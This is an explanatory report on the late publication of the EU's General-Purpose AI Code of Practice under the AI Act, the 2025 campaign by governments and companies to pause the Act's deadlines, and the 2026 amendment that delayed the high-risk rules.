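# The late EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the 2025 campaign to "stop the clock" on the AI Act

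## What was due on 2 May 2025, and why it came on 10 July

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that explains how developers of large AI models can comply with the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July, 69 days late and 23 days before the duties it covers began to apply. Shortly before then, European chief executives, start-up founders and some governments asked for a pause in parts of the Act, and the Commission refused.

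### The duties and the Code

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the law was still being negotiated, and legislators added a chapter on these models rather than wait years for another law. They left much of the detail to later "codes of practice". *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) described the result as a bandage over some of the hardest questions, which legislators had failed to settle in early 2024. The code's drafters would have to deal with those questions.

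Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament, define a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that is trained on a large amount of data and can handle many different kinds of task. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini are familiar examples. The "provider" is the company or body that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *EU Commission seeks stakeholder contributions to shape guidelines on GPAI models*, repeats a Commission example in which company A has company B build a model and A places it on the market, which makes A the provider.

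Every provider has four main duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of that article:

- It must keep technical documentation of the model, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it over on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers.
- It must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do.
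- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining.
- It must publish a summary of the content used for training, following an AI Office template.

Providers of open-source models with public weights are exempt from the documentation duties (the first two), unless their models carry "systemic risk". The term covers the most capable models, whose failures could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (Fortune, 2025), and the Commission can designate others. Under Article 55, providers of these models must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

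These legal phrases are short, and a company's engineers could read them in many ways. The Code turns them into 40 measures. On copyright, for instance, signatories promise that their web crawlers will obey robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner states what automated visitors may fetch. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider must also keep model documentation for ten years, answer a request from a company using its model within 14 days, and report an incident affecting critical infrastructure within two days. The measures are divided into three chapters. Transparency and Copyright apply to all GPAI providers, while Safety and Security applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk.

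Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet their duties under the AI Act either way. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other providers must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other providers. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which comes only from following harmonised standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission had still not requested any for GPAI models in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), so the Code remains the closest thing to a ready-made way to show compliance.

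The timetable for these duties runs over three years.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline for the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The GPAI duties begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can begin to enforce them, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

A company releasing a new model in September 2025 had legal duties from the first day, but the European Commission could not fine it until August 2026.

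### What the law provided for if the Code was late

Under Article 56(9) of the EU AI Act, codes of practice "shall be ready at the latest by 2 May 2025", which would have left providers three months to study the text before the duties in Articles 53 and 55 applied. The AI Office had to organise the drafting and then assess, together with the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, whether the code covered those duties.

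Under the same paragraph, the Commission could set common rules itself if no code could be finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the finished one inadequate. It would do so through an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the detail of an existing law. A committee of member-state experts votes on such acts and can block them by qualified majority.

Missing the 2 May deadline had no legal consequence of its own. If the code was still missing by the August date, the Commission "may" have issued its own rules instead, but it did not have to. Nothing in Article 56 makes the duties themselves wait for a code, so a company had no basis in the text for hoping that a late code would postpone its obligations. It might even have ended up with the Commission's rules in place of a document it had helped to shape.

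### Three drafts and a missed date

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024 and opened the drafting process on 30 September with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people, according to the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. In its announcement of the final text, the Commission put the number involved at "over 1,000 stakeholders", while Marcelin and Apraxine cite a Commission figure of nearly 1,400 for the first round.

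The chairs divided the work among four groups. One handled transparency and copyright, and the other three handled the assessment of systemic risk, technical ways of reducing it, and company governance. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows that the work of those three became the single Safety and Security chapter. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs in each round, because they would have to apply the Code.

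The first draft came out on 14 November 2024. The European Commission then expected to present the final document at a closing meeting in May 2025 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). Participants had two weeks to comment and sent in 354 written submissions. The second draft followed on 19 December. The Commission promised a third for the week of 17 February (*Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024).

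That third draft appeared on 11 March, about three weeks late. It had two commitments for all providers and sixteen more for those with systemic-risk models. Written comments closed on 30 March, which left the chairs barely a month to review them and finish the code. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) still gave May as the date for the final version. By the end of March, the drafting page gave a slightly looser date, "From May 2025".

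The Commission publicly but quietly gave up the deadline on 22 April, ten days before it fell. It opened a consultation, which ran until 22 May, on companion guidelines about who counts as a provider and which models the rules cover (European Commission's *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025)). In the same release, the Commission wrote that both the guidelines and the final Code would come "ahead of August 2025".

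On 2 May, the day of the deadline, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies received confirmation that the code would be late and that they might have to wait a couple more months, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that day in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice*. The following week, the AI Office sent participants a notice with the same "ahead of August" wording, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025).

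Drafting continued for two more months. On 3 July the chairs gave participants an overview of the final text at the closing meeting. The same day, according to Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025), the Commission planned to present the Code "in the coming days" but thought it might not apply until the end of the year. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that on 4 July a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in the law itself. The Code came out on 10 July. The AI Office and the AI Board published their assessment of its adequacy on 1 August, one day before the duties began, and the Commission never needed the fallback.

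### Why it was late

The AI Office's notice to participants said that it had prioritised "extended feedback cycles" at the request of "all stakeholders", and that it wanted to allow four weeks for the consultation on the guidelines. An AI Office official gave Euronews a more modest version of the first reason, saying the Commission had received "a number of requests" to keep consultations open longer (Kroet (2025), in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The crowded calendar makes the official explanation believable.

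It also explains little. The Commission chose to open a four-week consultation on the guidelines ten days before the deadline, and if the Code had to agree with them, that choice alone ruled out 2 May. Yet the Code came out before the guidelines. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a legal commentary dated 16 July, lists them as still to come, along with the template for the training-data summary. Officials may have aligned the two texts internally before publishing either. More importantly, "longer feedback" leaves open who wanted the extra time and what they wanted to change.

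The model makers wanted changes. Meta's global policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said in February that the company would not sign the code as then drafted, and Meta and Google both complained that the drafts went beyond the Act. CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, blamed the missed deadline on this overreach. Its policy manager told Haeck that "months" had gone on debates outside the agreed scope, including one about a proposal that legislators had already rejected. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued instead that big technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. The Commission replied that everyone had the same opportunity to take part, but the providers had separate workshops. CCIA pointed out that providers made up only 5 percent of the participants, though that share is a poor measure of their influence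 because the code depends on those few companies signing it.

That dependence is the best reason to think lobbying affected the date as well as the text. A voluntary code is of little use to a regulator if the leading developers refuse to sign it. Bertuzzi reported at the time that the Commission was delaying partly to secure the support of major AI companies amid US pressure, and partly to align the Code with the guidelines. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, wrote that the experts and the AI Office had spent the two months after the deadline trying to accommodate industry's concerns. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, took part in the process, so this account is informed but comes from an interested party. They also claimed that criticism from US companies and the Trump administration partly caused the delay, but this is an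 inference, and no official has said so publicly.

The American pressure is well documented. In a letter of late April, the US Mission to the EU objected that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act". Accounts of the letter differ. Stieffatre, in *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'*, writes that the mission called for the Code's withdrawal. The publishers' association STM, which had no reason to favour Washington, describes a letter that acknowledged improvements and asked for more flexibility and better protection of trade secrets. The passages Haeck quotes fit the milder account. The letter is unlikely to have been the original cause of the delay, because the Commission was already saying "ahead of August" on 22 April. Earlier pressure could have mattered more, since Vice President JD Vance had attacked European technology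 rules in Paris in February. The official who spoke to Euronews had not noticed any change in how US companies engaged after the change of administration, but that observation does not cover the US government.

Rightsholders were unhappy for the opposite reason. The association STM warned in *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the March draft could weaken existing copyright protections. It also reported that several governments, including Spain's, had called for a comprehensive revision before adoption. That claim rests on the word of STM, which was a party to the dispute. If it is right, at least one member state wanted to reopen the text when the AI Office needed to finalise it.

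On 25 March, people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, to object to a change in the code's third draft. The signatories were current and former members of the European Parliament, led by Brando Benifei, and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the member states under Spain's presidency. The first two drafts required providers of systemic-risk models to consider large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The first also listed disinformation, and the second listed large-scale manipulation that could threaten democratic values. The third made it optional for providers to consider risks to fundamental rights and democratic processes.

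The negotiators called this "dangerous, undemocratic" and said they had never intended it. They argued that the drafters had confused which providers Article 55 covers with which risks those providers must assess. A model's capabilities or reach determine whether its provider is covered, but a covered provider must assess all the systemic risks the model poses, including those to fundamental rights. A voluntary code, they said, could not narrow that legal duty. They urged Virkkunen to reject the Code if it did not reflect this.

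Benifei suspected American pressure behind the softer draft, and told Fortune it would be "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration. After meeting the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter, he thought there was room for improvement. The letter's effect on the calendar is a guess, but it plausibly made the last round harder, since companies were telling the chairs that the draft exceeded the law while the law's own negotiators were telling them it fell short. The negotiators got little of the substance they wanted. The final Code's list of risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must address covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offences and harmful manipulation, but not large-scale discrimination.

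## The case for a pause

In June 2025, while the chairs were still finishing the Code, governments and companies began asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act, meaning to use legislation to postpone duties that were already law. They used the same slogan for different requests. Some wanted a two-year delay and others didn't specify a length, and several were mainly worried about high-risk AI systems, which the Code does not cover.

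High-risk systems are those used where a mistake could endanger someone's safety or livelihood, such as software that screens job applicants or loan requests. As of mid-2025, the rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, a year after the GPAI duties. Companies were still waiting for official guidance on both sets of rules, in the form of the Code for GPAI providers and harmonised standards for makers of high-risk systems.

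| Date in 2025 | Who | Delay requested | Were GPAI duties included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Denmark | Open to one if standards were late | Not mentioned |
| 6 June | Poland | Until compliance tools were ready | Yes, if the Code was late |
| 6 June | Czechia | Two years | Unclear |
| 6 June | Germany | Open to longer deadlines | Not mentioned |
| 25 June | Sweden | A pause of no stated length | Not mentioned |
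| 26 June | CCIA Europe | Until the missing elements were in place | Yes |
| 30 June | Start-ups and investors | Until the law was clear | Yes |
| 3 July | EU AI Champions Initiative | Two years | Yes |

### The governments

Poland put the idea on the ministers' agenda. It held the rotating presidency of the Council, where member states' governments meet, and had spent the spring asking industry associations how to simplify EU digital law. Its summary, the Council of the European Union's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), lists a "stop-the-clock" among the ideas it had collected. The EU had just postponed sustainability rules this way, and the associations wanted the same for technology laws "if compliance tools like standards are not available". Poland offered these ideas "for further analysis" rather than as proposals, although Bertuzzi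 (2025), in *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table*, reported the pause as a proposal.

Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital minister, argued for pausing "certain parts" of the Act when ministers met in Luxembourg on 6 June, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. He wanted a plan to accompany the pause, saying it would be "in vain" to "postpone the enforcement for 12 months and do nothing in the meantime" (PYMNTS's *Possible Delay in Implementing EU AI Act Now Formally on the Table* (2025)).

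A few days later he made clear that the missing tools included the Code. *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that he also saw that the Commission did not expect to propose an amendment before the last quarter of the year, although the GPAI duties would apply in August. For the months in between, he suggested an informal understanding that the Commission would not take member states to court for failing to implement the law. That would have done little for model providers, since the AI Office, not national governments, supervises them.

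Czechia asked for a two-year delay, but reports differ on what it would cover. According to Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, deputy minister Jan Kavalírek wanted to postpone every part of the Act not yet in place, which would have included the GPAI duties. heise online's *AI Regulation* reports that he asked to postpone only some of those parts. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, did not specify a length, but was "very open to reviewing the extension of implementation deadlines" because technical standards were late, Table.Media reported. Spain's minister, Óscar López, was wary: "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks." Most of the other governments kept quiet because they had not had time to agree a position at home (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries asked for their wish-list for 'simplification' of digital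 rules*), so the open support on 6 June came from a handful of states.

Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, called in Luxembourg for a moratorium on new digital rules, not on the AI Act. She had set out her view of the Act two weeks earlier in a written answer to the Danish parliament (Stage (2025), in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Alexander Ryle (LA) stillet den 25. april 2025*). She was ready to postpone the Act if the standards were late, but thought a moratorium would create more uncertainty, and saw no need to change the Act's basic principles. In July, when Denmark had taken over the presidency, she went somewhat further. She told Kroet (2025), in *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister*, that there were "no sacred cows" and that a planned package to simplify digital law should cover the AI Act too.

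The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was the first head of government to call for a pause. His office confirmed the call on 25 June, the day before an EU summit (Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure*). He had told the Swedish parliament that it was "confusing" for the Act to come into force "without there being common standards" (quoted in Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*). His minister for EU affairs later told parliament that he had raised AI rules and the need for common standards at the summit, but her brief account does not mention a pause (Riksdagen's *Uppteckningar vid EU-nämndens sammanträden* (2025)). In a July letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, Kristersson asked for a "grace period" (MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025)).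 If he meant the term strictly, this was a milder request than a pause, because duties still apply during a grace period and regulators only hold off on penalising companies.

### The companies

CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, made its main appeal in a press release on 26 June, the first day of the summit. It urged leaders to have the Commission postpone the Act "until all missing elements are in place", and gave the GPAI rules as its chief example of duties that lacked guidance. One of its managers summed up the request as "pause and simplify".

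Kristersson's call also prompted a letter from start-ups. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, drafted it within days and gathered nearly 30 signatories, including Lovable's co-founder Anton Osika and the investor Harry Stebbings. Sifted published it on 30 June in *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). The signatories feared a "rushed ticking time bomb". They wanted a pause until the law was clear, and pointed to the late Code (MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025)).

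The best-known letter followed on 3 July. It came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. News reports differ on the number of signatories, from 44 in Firstpost's *European firms in panic over EU's AI Act* to about 50 organisations in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act*. The initiative's page listed 58 names in July 2026, representing 52 companies, five associations and the initiative itself. The signatories include the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral.

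Some reports named companies that are not on that list. Kroet's *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* mentioned Siemens, but the signatory is Siemens Energy, a separate company. Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025) said Alphabet and Meta had signed the letter. Neither is listed, and the mistake makes an appeal from European industry look like one from American model makers.

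The signatories urged the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" before "key obligations" took effect. This would have delayed the obligations for GPAI models to August 2027 and those for high-risk systems to August 2028. They wanted the pause to allow for "reasonable implementation by companies" and "further simplification of the new rules". They mentioned the missing Code once, in half a sentence, and wrote mostly about competitiveness and EU rules they called "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex". They accepted that AI must "of course" be subject to "simplified and practical regulation".

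They were also very late. The GPAI duties would take effect in 30 days, and a postponement needed a Commission proposal and approval from both the European Parliament and the member states.

### Why a pause seemed reasonable

The case is easiest to see for a company planning to release a model in September 2025. In early July, providers had one month left before the duties applied, instead of the planned three, and the final text had still not been published. The company could base its compliance work on the March draft and perhaps have to redo it, or it could wait and risk missing the date. The EU had caused this problem, and it seems unfair to make companies bear the consequences. Stage Olsen later made the same point about the high-risk standards, saying, "It's our fault if we're not ready" (Stieffatre, in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*).

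Uncertainty also hurts small companies more than large ones. A large company can pay lawyers to prepare for several versions of a rule. Julia Elf, co-founder of Schildt's new company, told Sifted that the "bigger players will probably be fine" and that she expected less innovation and more concentration. If she is right, a law partly aimed at the most powerful AI developers would strengthen their position.

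Companies that only use models had reason to worry too. Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company whose founder signed the July letter, feared that American developers would keep their latest models out of Europe and leave European companies with worse tools than their competitors (Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025)). The US Chamber of Commerce made the same argument on behalf of the developers.

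A pause would also have helped regulators. *The Washington Effect*, a commentary from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, pointed out that the AI Office still had to hire inspectors and that several governments had not appointed their national authorities. It argued that a delay would be credible only if it required visible progress on tasks like these, and that critics would otherwise see it as a concession to industry.

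### How much of this applied to GPAI models?

Only two of the 58 signatories are known mainly for general-purpose models: Mistral, which develops language models, and Black Forest Labs, which develops image generators. A few others train their own models, such as ElevenLabs with synthetic speech, though a model that does one kind of task may fall outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. Most of the rest are companies in other industries that use AI, including an airline, a supermarket chain, a sugar producer and a company best known for jigsaw puzzles.

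The GPAI duties partly benefit these companies, because providers must give them information about the models they build on. A two-year pause would have delayed that information.

Their concrete complaints were mostly about other parts of the Act. Weber said Mirakl was "comfortable with 90%" of it. He complained that nobody could say how much a company may change an AI system before it becomes the system's provider, and that 27 countries might interpret the rules differently. Synthesia, a start-up that makes AI video, also warned that countries might enforce the Act differently. That is a fair worry for high-risk systems, which national authorities supervise, but much less so for GPAI models.

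The figures quoted for small companies have the same limitation. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cited initial compliance costs of €300,000 to €400,000 for a small firm, and about €29,000 a year per system after that, but these figures were for developers of high-risk systems. CCIA pointed to a survey from Amazon's cloud business in which two-thirds of European companies were unsure of their obligations (Storyboard18's *EU tech lobby urges leaders to press pause on AI Act*). Amazon belongs to CCIA, and the survey is not evidence about the GPAI duties in particular.

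The governments' complaint about missing standards hardly applied to GPAI either. The Commission had not asked for harmonised standards for GPAI models, so no GPAI provider was waiting for any in August 2025. Germany and Denmark linked their openness to a pause to standards, and Kristersson spoke of "common standards" without distinguishing between the two sets of rules. Poland was the exception, because Standerski explicitly included the Code. After the Code was published, governments' proposals became narrower. In October Denmark suggested a one-year pause for the high-risk requirements (MLex's *Danish proposals to simplify EU digital rules include AI law requirements delay* (2025)), and Poland later proposed suspending penalties for high-risk systems for six or 12 months (MLex's *Delay EU AI Act's penalty regime by six or 12 months*). The amendment the EU passed in 2026 also postponed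 the high-risk rules and did not change the GPAI dates.

That leaves a small number of model providers with a real grievance, but one that justified far less than a two-year pause. The promised three months, counted from the Code's publication, would have ended on 10 October 2025. A pause until then would have restored what the legislators intended, and the signatories asked for one roughly ten times as long. Several of the largest providers asked for less in private. In early June, representatives of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and OpenAI told a member of Commissioner Virkkunen's staff that they wanted "sufficient time" after the final text to carry out its commitments, according to minutes quoted by PYMNTS. Google and others also asked for a grace period.

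The argument about losing American models was plausible but is harder to judge, because the July letter gives no example of a withheld model or a lost investment. It is also unclear how a pause alone would help. A developer deterred by the duties themselves would face the same duties two years later, unless the EU used the time to change them.

### Time to comply, or time to rewrite

The campaign's two purposes call for pauses that end under different conditions. A pause for readiness gives companies time to comply with the law as it stands, so it would naturally end once the missing guidance is published and companies have had some time to read it. A pause for revision gives legislators time to change the law, so publishing a code would not end it.

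Standerski's proposal was mostly of the first kind, though he also wanted amendments to make digital laws more coherent. He knew its weakness, which is that companies help write the technical standards and have a reason to be slow if late standards move the deadline. Civil society groups thought this had already happened. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) called industry's appeal to late standards "especially regrettable", because industry was mainly responsible for the delay. This objection is stronger against delaying the high-risk rules than the GPAI rules, since independent chairs and the AI Office were in charge of drafting the Code.

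The July letter asked for both kinds of pause, but the two years it requested make much more sense as time for revision. The signatories wrote that postponement would "create the room" to look for ways to simplify the GPAI rules, the high-risk rules and digital regulation more broadly, and that they had "detailed proposals" ready. Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little and saw no point in a pause unless legislators revised the law in the meantime (osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*). Helzer and Torres likewise wrote that "the problem isn't just timing, it's substance."

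Supporters of a pause also disagreed on what to change. Sifted's *Startups rally against AI Act ahead of crunch EU meeting* (2025) quotes the founder of a Swedish drone maker who wanted the whole Act "rethought". The co-founder of Epidemic Sound, a music company, wanted more time because he feared the Code would weaken the copyright duties. A pause could give both founders time, but any revision would have disappointed one of them.

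Calls to rewrite the Act also began before the Code was delayed and continued after it was published. In 2023, before the Act was adopted, more than 150 managers of European companies asked legislators to reconsider it, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. In 2026, months after the Code was published, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, still called for a pause until at least August 2028, including for the GPAI rules. The stated reason was to allow time for a "comprehensive, competitiveness-driven review" of the law.

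## The case for keeping the dates, and how far the refusal held

The Commission took four weeks to refuse a delay. When ministers discussed Poland's idea in Luxembourg on 6 June, Andrews reports, Virkkunen told them "we should not rule out" delaying parts of the law if standards and guidelines came late. According to heise online, she also warned at the meeting that merely discussing a delay would make companies less willing to apply the rules. Her own remark could have had that effect, since it gave companies that took it seriously a reason to put off preparing.

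At the start of July she told Politico that the Commission would decide by the end of August. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that this decision concerned the high-risk rules and would depend on whether their standards were ready. Other accounts didn't mention that it was limited to the high-risk rules. Roccia's *A view from Brussels*, for example, described it as a decision about pausing the Act. The difference matters because a decision in late August would have come weeks after the GPAI duties began.

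On 4 July, the day after the chief executives published their letter, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the Commission would say yes or no. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied, "There is no stop the clock," and also ruled out a grace period and a pause. According to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), he said Parliament and the member states had written the dates into law: February 2025 for the Act's prohibitions, August 2025 for GPAI models and August 2026 for high-risk systems. He said the Commission had to enforce that text and there was "very little we can do about it".

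Regnier instead offered companies some flexibility on the Code. He said the Commission would present it within days but could discuss when it would be "implemented", possibly at the end of 2025. When a reporter asked what implementing a voluntary code meant, Regnier explained that companies could sign the Code once it was out, and that the open question was when signatories wanted to commit to it. He was not referring to the publication date or the legal duties.

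On 3 July, a spokesperson said that the AI Board was discussing "the timing to implement the Code of Practice". Some journalists took this to mean the date of publication, and Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that the Code might come at the end of the year, six months late. The Commission published it a week after the spokesperson's statement.

The refusal was weaker on high-risk systems. Another reporter at the briefing said Virkkunen had told an interviewer that she expected the standards in August, would decide then, and thought companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. The reporter added that the standards were not due until summer 2026. Regnier replied that they would "be ready when they will be ready" and did not withdraw her promise to decide in August. But if companies should have a year with the final standards, and those would arrive in mid-2026, the high-risk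 rules could not sensibly apply in August 2026. IAPP noted that a second spokesperson had told Euractiv that "all options remain open" for the digital simplification package planned for the end of the year.

### Was the law really in the way?

Regnier was right that the Commission cannot suspend a law that Parliament and the Council have adopted. But it is the only EU body that can propose an amendment. The legal deadlines explain why the Commission had to enforce the dates while they were in force, but not why it did not ask legislators to move them.

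Legislators had postponed other deadlines quickly that spring. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/794* (2025) delayed sustainability reporting by two years for companies that had not yet started, and gave the largest companies another year before they had to check their operations and suppliers for harm to people and the environment. The Commission proposed these delays on 26 February 2025, according to Linklaters' *European Parliament approves the “Stop-the-Clock” part of the Omnibus proposal* (2025). The directive entered into force 50 days later, on 17 April.

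Legislators took several shortcuts to move that quickly. Parliament voted 427 to 221 to use its urgent procedure (European Parliament, *Sustainability and due diligence*), which let the proposal skip the committee stage (the law firm Ashurst, *EU Parliament adopts Stop-the-clock Omnibus Proposal and process to simplify ESRS starts*, 2025). Members then accepted the Commission's text unchanged. The legislators also waived the eight weeks that national parliaments normally have to examine a draft.

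The chief executives published their letter 30 days before the GPAI duties began. If the Commission had made a proposal that day and legislators had repeated their spring pace, the delay would have taken effect on 22 August, 20 days too late. The eight weeks for national parliaments are by themselves longer than the time left. Legislators could have backdated a postponement, and even one passed in the autumn would have come well before the first possible fines in August 2026. In the meantime, though, companies would have been subject to duties that might be lifted.

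The Commission had more time earlier in the year. At the same pace, a proposal made on 6 June, when the ministers met, would have become law by 26 July. On 22 April, when the Commission quietly gave up the Code's deadline, 102 days remained. By July it could hardly have delivered what it was refusing, but it had itself let the time run out. Not making a proposal in the spring was a political choice, and the best arguments for that choice were also political.

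### The opponents' case

On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts wrote to Virkkunen and two other commissioners to oppose any delay. Amnesty International, the consumer federation BEUC and AlgorithmWatch were among the signatories, and EDRi published the letter. Regnier had ruled out a pause five days earlier, but the signatories feared that the coming simplification package would reopen the Act.

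The signatories mainly worried that a delay would lead to a weaker law. They pointed to the same sustainability package that supporters of a pause took as their model. Along with the postponement, the Commission had proposed changes that in their view "significantly diluted" the sustainability laws, and the European Ombudsman was investigating how it had prepared them. The signatories were right that the delay and the changes were linked from the start, because legislators justified part of the extra time in the directive by a "parallel legislative proposal" to reduce the duties. The chief executives openly called for a similar combination for AI.

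The signatories accused industry of causing the delay it complained about, but they were referring to the high-risk standards. On the Code, they complained that industry had too much influence over the content. One signatory, Corporate Europe Observatory, had complained to the Ombudsman about an alleged conflict of interest at the AI Office. Even if that complaint was justified, it would not show that model providers made the Code late. A small provider that had never attended a workshop still had the same 23 days as Google.

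Finally, the signatories saw no "credible evidence" that deregulation was necessary or would work, and asked for an impact assessment and a public consultation before any change. That was a fair demand, since legislators had finished the law only a year earlier. The campaigners had not met it for GPAI models, because their cost figures concerned high-risk systems. But the signatories gave no figures on how much a delay would harm the public, and they did not discuss the preparation time that providers had lost. They wanted the Commission to catch up on its own work. For example, it had not yet set up the Advisory Forum, through which the Act gives civil society a formal say.

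Roccia described a more practical worry among some opponents, that a pause would politicise a technical process when many organisations were already building their compliance programmes. Those organisations would have spent money early, while competitors that waited got two more years. Virkkunen's warning in June rested on much the same reasoning, because companies have little reason to meet a deadline they expect to move.

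The members of the European Parliament who raised objections in mid-2025 were mainly against a long delay. IAPP reported that Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, thought "a delay is acceptable" but feared that a long one would deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work". *AI Act pause should not hinder legal stability, EU lawmaker says* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports a similar view from Aura Salla, a centre-right member, who thought a short delay might help to "get our act together" but that companies also needed stability. By their reasoning, a few months to make up for the late Code might have been acceptable, but two years would have been hard to defend. Benifei and the other negotiators who had written to Virkkunen in March were defending the Code's content, not its date.

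### What the EU postponed in 2026

August passed without the decision Virkkunen had promised. On 23 September she said she opposed a delay, although the Commission was still considering whether to propose one in November or December, according to *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The same day, 31 NGOs urged her in a letter to keep to the timetable (Agence Europe, *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation*).

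That month Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, thought the Code and the Commission's guidelines had clarified the rules for GPAI models, but said the high-risk stage should wait "until we better understand the drawbacks", according to Sifted's *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*. The EU eventually followed this distinction between the GPAI and high-risk rules.

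On 19 November 2025, four and a half months after Regnier's refusal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Legislators did not hurry this time, and in February 2026 the German industry federation BDI warned that the ordinary procedure might be too slow to move the dates in time (BDI's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). The amendment entered into force only six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

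| Step | Sustainability delay | Digital Omnibus on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 26 February 2025 | 19 November 2025 |
| Parliament's final vote | 3 April 2025 | 16 June 2026 |
| Council's decision | 14 April 2025 | 29 June 2026 |
| Publication | 16 April 2025 | 24 July 2026 |
| Entry into force | 17 April 2025 | 27 July 2026 |
| Days from proposal to entry into force | 50 | 250 |

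The official text of the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and records Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives the adoption date as 29 May 2026, which cannot be right given those dates and may be a slip for 29 June. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms the dates of publication and entry into force. Parliament passed the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release.

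The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, by sixteen months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, by twelve months, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Both delays were shorter than the two years the chief executives had asked for.

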